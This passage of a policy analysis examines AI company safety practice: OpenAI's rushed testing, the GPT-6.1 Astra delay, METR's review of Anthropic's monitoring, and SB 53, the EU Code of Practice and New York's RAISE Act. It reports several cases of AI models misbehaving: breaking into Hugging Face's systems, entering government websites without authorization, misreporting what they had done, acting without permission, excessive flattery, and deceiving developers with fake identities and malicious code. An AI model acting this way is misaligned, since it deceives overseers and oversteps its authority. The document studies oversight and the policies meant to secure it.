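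OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the tests had been sufficient, but that the company was rethinking its approach because it had not been the best one. Deepa Seetharaman later reported in the Wall Street Journal that analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In August 2024, OpenAI published an assessment that rated the model as borderline "medium" for persuasion, a level at which its framework permitted release. So the rush doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to release a model that its framework prohibited, but the company did launch GPT-4o before it had settled how persuasive the model was.

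In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to sometimes only days. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who worked on those tests said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a much more capable model. Criddle also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

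OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released ones. The point about efficiency is reasonable, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight and days spent testing are a poor measure of how much a company has learned. But automation helps least with problems that nobody has thought to write a test for, and people need time to find those. METR noted that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

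Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. In May 2025 the company explained that some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but it released the update because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and its other numbers looked good.

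### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has since delayed two releases in its Astra series over safety, and only the first delay can be traced to a specific rule. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release.

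The other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models could use tools.

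Under the new arrangements, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Much other research stayed on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, because the pause had interrupted that too.

These measures went further than OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which stayed the same. Critics usually fear that practice will become laxer than policy. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the 2023 original obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

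OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were now sufficient. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra soon afterward.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to launch in October. On 28 September Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was dropping the release because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the statement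 quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI has not said which bar Jain meant. The table lists the written rules that might have applied.

| Possible rule | Why it might have applied | Why it may not have |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment for models with Critical hacking abilities | OpenAI did not cite the framework or give GPT-6.1's level |
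| Promise of May 2025 to block launches over problems such as deception | Deception was one of the two reasons Jain gave | OpenAI has not linked the two |
| Requirement of August 2026 for stronger evidence of alignment | GPT-6.1 did poorly on alignment tests | The requirement concerns training, and OpenAI has published no pass mark |
| Alignment test before internal use | A model that fails cannot go into use | It controls use inside the company, not public release |
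| Guidelines on safety cases, published 28 September 2026 | They ask for a structured argument that a model is safe | They concern training and were still at an early stage |

The test before internal use comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains the guidelines and says that the company was still working on a framework to turn them into firm practice. The promise of May 2025 fits best, because it is about launches and mentions deception. But staff may have used an unpublished internal standard, or no fixed standard at all.

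It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but none of the reports identifies Jain as the decision-maker. Officially, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. Most likely, researchers objected and the leaders agreed. If so, the decision reflects well on the leaders' judgment in September 2026, but it is not evidence of a rule that would bind different leaders, or the same leaders under more competitive pressure.

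Agreement was easier than in 2024 because releasing a model known to be more deceptive than the last one would have been very awkward that week. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models only the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Altman was calling for the whole industry to slow down and was about to address OpenAI's annual developer conference, while other AI executives prepared to meet President Trump. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

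The delay also cost OpenAI less than canceling a new product would have. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and so popular that OpenAI had run short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The company planned to build later versions from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision. Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that talk of safety problems seemed to be worrying investors, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely. But Jackson objects to a private company making such decisions alone, because it has a financial interest in the outcome and its competitors may be less careful.

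The case also shows a weakness in judging a model by its predecessor. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day of the GPT-6.1 news, as Jackson recounts, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into shared software. The model often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. If a developer requires only that each model behave at least as well as the last, it can detect a decline but still release a model with the same faults as its predecessor.

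Since September, OpenAI has acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Astra can't show whether the difference came from better rules, more influential staff, more dangerous models or public pressure, because too much changed between them.

### An outside look at Anthropic's practice

While OpenAI was pausing training in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months later, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's case, the claim in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

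METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for judging the company's safety work because a model that can't do much harm is safe whether or not anyone is monitoring it, and this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. METR called the evidence in the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

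Anthropic had given METR examples that it left out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Few outsiders have been able to compare a company's public account of its safeguards with private evidence. One review of one company can't show how common such gaps are, but it is a reason to discount public descriptions of monitoring at companies that nobody has checked, including OpenAI's description of its new system. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material that made it look worse.

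METR had to judge the quality of the monitoring from examples. To judge whether Anthropic was likely to improve the monitoring in time, an outsider would also want to know how many people work on it and how much computing power they have.

### What headcounts and computing budgets would show

No leading AI company regularly publishes figures on safety staffing and spending, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work has grown or shrunk relative to the rest of the business. A safety team can grow while its share of the staff shrinks. If a company goes from 30 safety researchers among 1,000 employees to 60 among 5,000, its safety team doubles but falls from 3% to 1.2% of the staff. Both the company's reports of growth and its critics' reports of decline could then be accurate.

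Without figures, it is also hard to tell a reorganization from a cut. When OpenAI says it has spread a team's members across its research groups, those people may be doing the same work with more influence, or they may have moved on to improving the product. Headcounts from before and after the change would help settle this, as would a record of how much computing power safety researchers requested and received.

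The public record of release decisions is incomplete. GPT-6.1 Astra became known because a newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed the story. A company could cancel or delay a model without telling anyone, or release one over its researchers' objections, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often safety staff win. A company could correct this by publishing, for each model, how many days testers had with the final version, which tests were unfinished at launch, and whether anyone with a formal role in the decision had objected.

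Companies would have to agree on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a security engineer protects trade secrets as well as model weights. The definition can also change, as when OpenAI's 20% for superintelligence became 20% for safety across the company. A published budget would therefore be of little use unless the company also listed the projects it paid for and kept the same definition from year to year.

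## Laws that hold companies to their own policies

In California, the EU and New York, a company writes its own safety policy, and the law requires it to publish the policy and follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and lawmakers do not have to prescribe tests that might be out of date within a year. But because the company writes the policy, it also decides what a regulator can punish it for.

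### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, model weight security and the risks of using models inside the company.

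The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the bill passed, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could apparently comply even if it set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, as long as it described them honestly and followed them.

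When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The company has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", and the company doesn't need permission to make changes, so it can weaken its framework as often as it likes if it explains why. Zhu points out that the justification doesn't have to list what changed.

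Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

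Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident, one of the most serious failures of control so far, unless it fell into the last category.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. This matters because staff are often the only people who can compare the framework with what the company does. The protection works best when the framework is specific, because a broken promise to test every model for two weeks is easier to recognize than a broken promise to test "as appropriate".

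### What the legislature removed

Earlier versions of the bill dealt more directly with vague promises and hidden breaches. One draft in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". From 2030, companies would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols.

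Legislators dropped both requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The final penalty of $1 million is very small for the companies it covers. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005% of revenue. That developer earns about $385 million a week, so if delaying a model by a week to finish tests cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $3.85 million, more than the fine. But the law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court that counted each day or each missed test separately could impose a much larger total.

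### How the EU and New York differ

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write their own frameworks, but the Code specifies more of the contents than SB 53 does. According to Zhu, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the update within five business days.

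The AI Office therefore has the old and new texts and can compare them without relying on the company's account, though it may have too few staff to do so.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version amended the one the legislature first passed by adopting California's revenue threshold and delaying enforcement. It also reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

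Much of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 word for word, but some differences could matter. The Act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any change in the schedule for internal risk summaries, and can make rules. No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs.

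| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Model duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Has to meet the Code's own requirements | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics |
| Review | At least yearly | At least every 12 months | At least yearly |
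| After a change | New text and justification published within 30 days | Changelog, with the update sent to the AI Office within five business days | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can seek or impose it | State attorney general | European Commission | State attorney general |

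New York's office has a budget and a rulemaking power that California's regulators lack. It could use its rules to decide how much detail frameworks need, which would make vague ones harder to defend. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in might not be reportable there either. Illinois has since passed its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

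### The first accusation under SB 53

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to enforce a policy that a company wrote itself. The group argued that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating triggered extra safeguards, while OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

Nolan reports that OpenAI gave its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. The company admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence, which it calls long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

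The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous may be a weaker defense than it appears. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would read a safety framework the same way. If they did, companies would have a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

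If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework left that judgment largely to OpenAI, and the state would have to show that the company had judged wrongly or not followed its own process. This would be difficult without access to the test results and internal discussions.

If the clarification narrowed the framework, it was arguably a material change that OpenAI had to publish and justify within 30 days. OpenAI had no further duty if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. A company that can settle unclear wording in the safety report for each new model can change its framework without declaring a revision.

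The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had apparently taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation still brought OpenAI some bad publicity. The group was able to make it within days of the release because it could quote the public framework.

### California sues under older laws

California acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September 2026, it subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. The state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activities, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

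The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

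Although the complaint accuses a company of breaking its own safety policies, its title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. But the older laws let the state ask a judge to order changes at the company, while SB 53 only lets it seek fines for breaking a framework. They also don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

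In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had opposed before passage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the changes to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request could reflect a real change of mind, and it is also a sensible position for a company under investigation that would rather have its competitors face the same rules.

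SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for penalties over a company's framework, but private groups have also sued under the older Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November with the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organizations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

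The state also negotiated separate concessions from OpenAI in October 2025, before the company restructured. One was that "safety will be prioritized", in the words of the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A promise this general would be hard to enforce without more specific terms.

### Whether enforcement encourages vague promises

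A legally binding framework gives a company reason to keep the promises in it and to avoid making promises it might break. Suppose a company that releases ten models a year considers promising to test the final version of each one for 14 days. If each model has a one-in-five chance of falling behind schedule, the company can expect to break the promise twice a year and pay up to $2 million in fines. It can expect to avoid those fines by writing that it "may" test for 14 days.

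A two-million-dollar fine is too small to worry a company of this size. The lawsuit behind it matters more, because it brings bad headlines and lets the state demand internal documents. These consequences would be much the same if the fine were smaller, and a company can avoid most of them by writing "may" instead of "will" in its policy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. Johnston was criticizing OpenAI, but his remark also shows how easily a cautious lawyer could satisfy the law.

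Some evidence fits this concern. Six months after SB 53 took effect, xAI removed the numerical limit on dishonesty from its framework. Anthropic's commitments on security audits also became less specific when it moved them into its compliance document.

But companies were already writing vague policies before the law could punish them for breaking specific ones. Zhu found 69 material changes to thresholds and triggers across the revisions, and companies repeatedly removed numbers. Google DeepMind removed the number from its AI research threshold a week before California's governor signed SB 53. A company may also remove a number because the test behind it has become outdated.

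Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, instead tightened its conditions for accepting risk, although SB 53 had by then made stricter wording legally riskier. Evidently, either the law doesn't push every company toward vaguer wording, or other pressures can outweigh that pressure.

The evidence that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their policies is no stronger. Silent changes did not become less common after it took effect. In its compliance document, Anthropic promises a changelog as well as the justification that SB 53 requires. Zhu found that the changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check its descriptions against them.

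Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the new text would be enough. The requirement would make it much harder to hide an abandoned commitment and would be little burden on companies. It wouldn't stop them from writing vague promises, and it might encourage them to, since a vague promise rarely needs revising.

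New York may provide a better test from January 2027. A company covered by both states' laws will probably find it easier to write one framework that meets the stricter standard. If frameworks become more specific after that date, the words "in detail" in New York's law will be one plausible reason. If they don't, the requirement's effect will depend largely on whether New York's new office is willing to reject a framework.

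### What a separate voluntary policy can avoid

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. This reduces its legal risk but doesn't eliminate it, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements in any document about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a voluntary policy describes a safeguard that the company doesn't have, the attorney general could sue over it. The November lawsuit similarly relies on what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

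The law protects a company's voluntary promises about the future less than its claims about what it already does. "We filter every conversation for weapons requests" is either true or false today, while "we will pause if our safeguards are not ready" states an intention, and the company can later announce that it has changed its mind. Unless it never meant to keep the promise, it's hard to say that the original statement was misleading. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment openly in February 2026 without any obvious breach of SB 53.

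### Lessons from pollution control

US environmental regulators have long experience with companies that promise to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and examines which of those that reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency then improved their compliance. These facilities reported under a program that reduces penalties for companies that disclose violations and commit to preventing more.

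Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to obey the law but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

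*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a program with much weaker oversight. The main US chemical industry association created it after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the program's principles and codes of practice but faced no explicit sanctions for falling short. King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies.

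King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier operations were more likely to join. They found no evidence that the program sped up members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Their explanation is that poor performers could join for the good reputation and leave the work to others. Both studies are observational, so companies that joined or attracted inspectors may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture.

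Responsible Care most resembles the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Companies could take credit for signing whether or not they followed through, and Mistral and Z.ai faced no penalty for failing to publish frameworks. Based on King and Lenox's results, we would expect more such cases, and little improvement in safety from membership alone. SB 53 partly solves this problem, because large developers can't opt out and the state can fine them. But it punishes a company for breaking its own rules, so a company with weak rules can still gain a reputation for compliance.

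Short and Toffel's results are less encouraging for SB 53. The law compels companies to adopt a framework under threat of penalties but provides for little inspection. In the study, companies followed through more often when they faced less coercion and more inspection. Developers that published frameworks before any law required them might therefore do better than those that wrote one to meet a deadline, though all of them would need closer supervision than California now provides. The EU comes closer to providing it because its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. By the same reasoning, a regulator with limited staff should first inspect the companies with the worst records.

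The comparison with the Clean Air Act has an important limit, because companies did not write the Act's standards and inspectors knew what a violation looked like. An AI company can follow its own framework perfectly and still be unsafe if the framework requires too little.

King and Lenox could also compare members with nonmembers because chemical plants had to publish their emissions every year. AI companies have no equivalent duty. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals, so outsiders won't be able to use it to compare companies.
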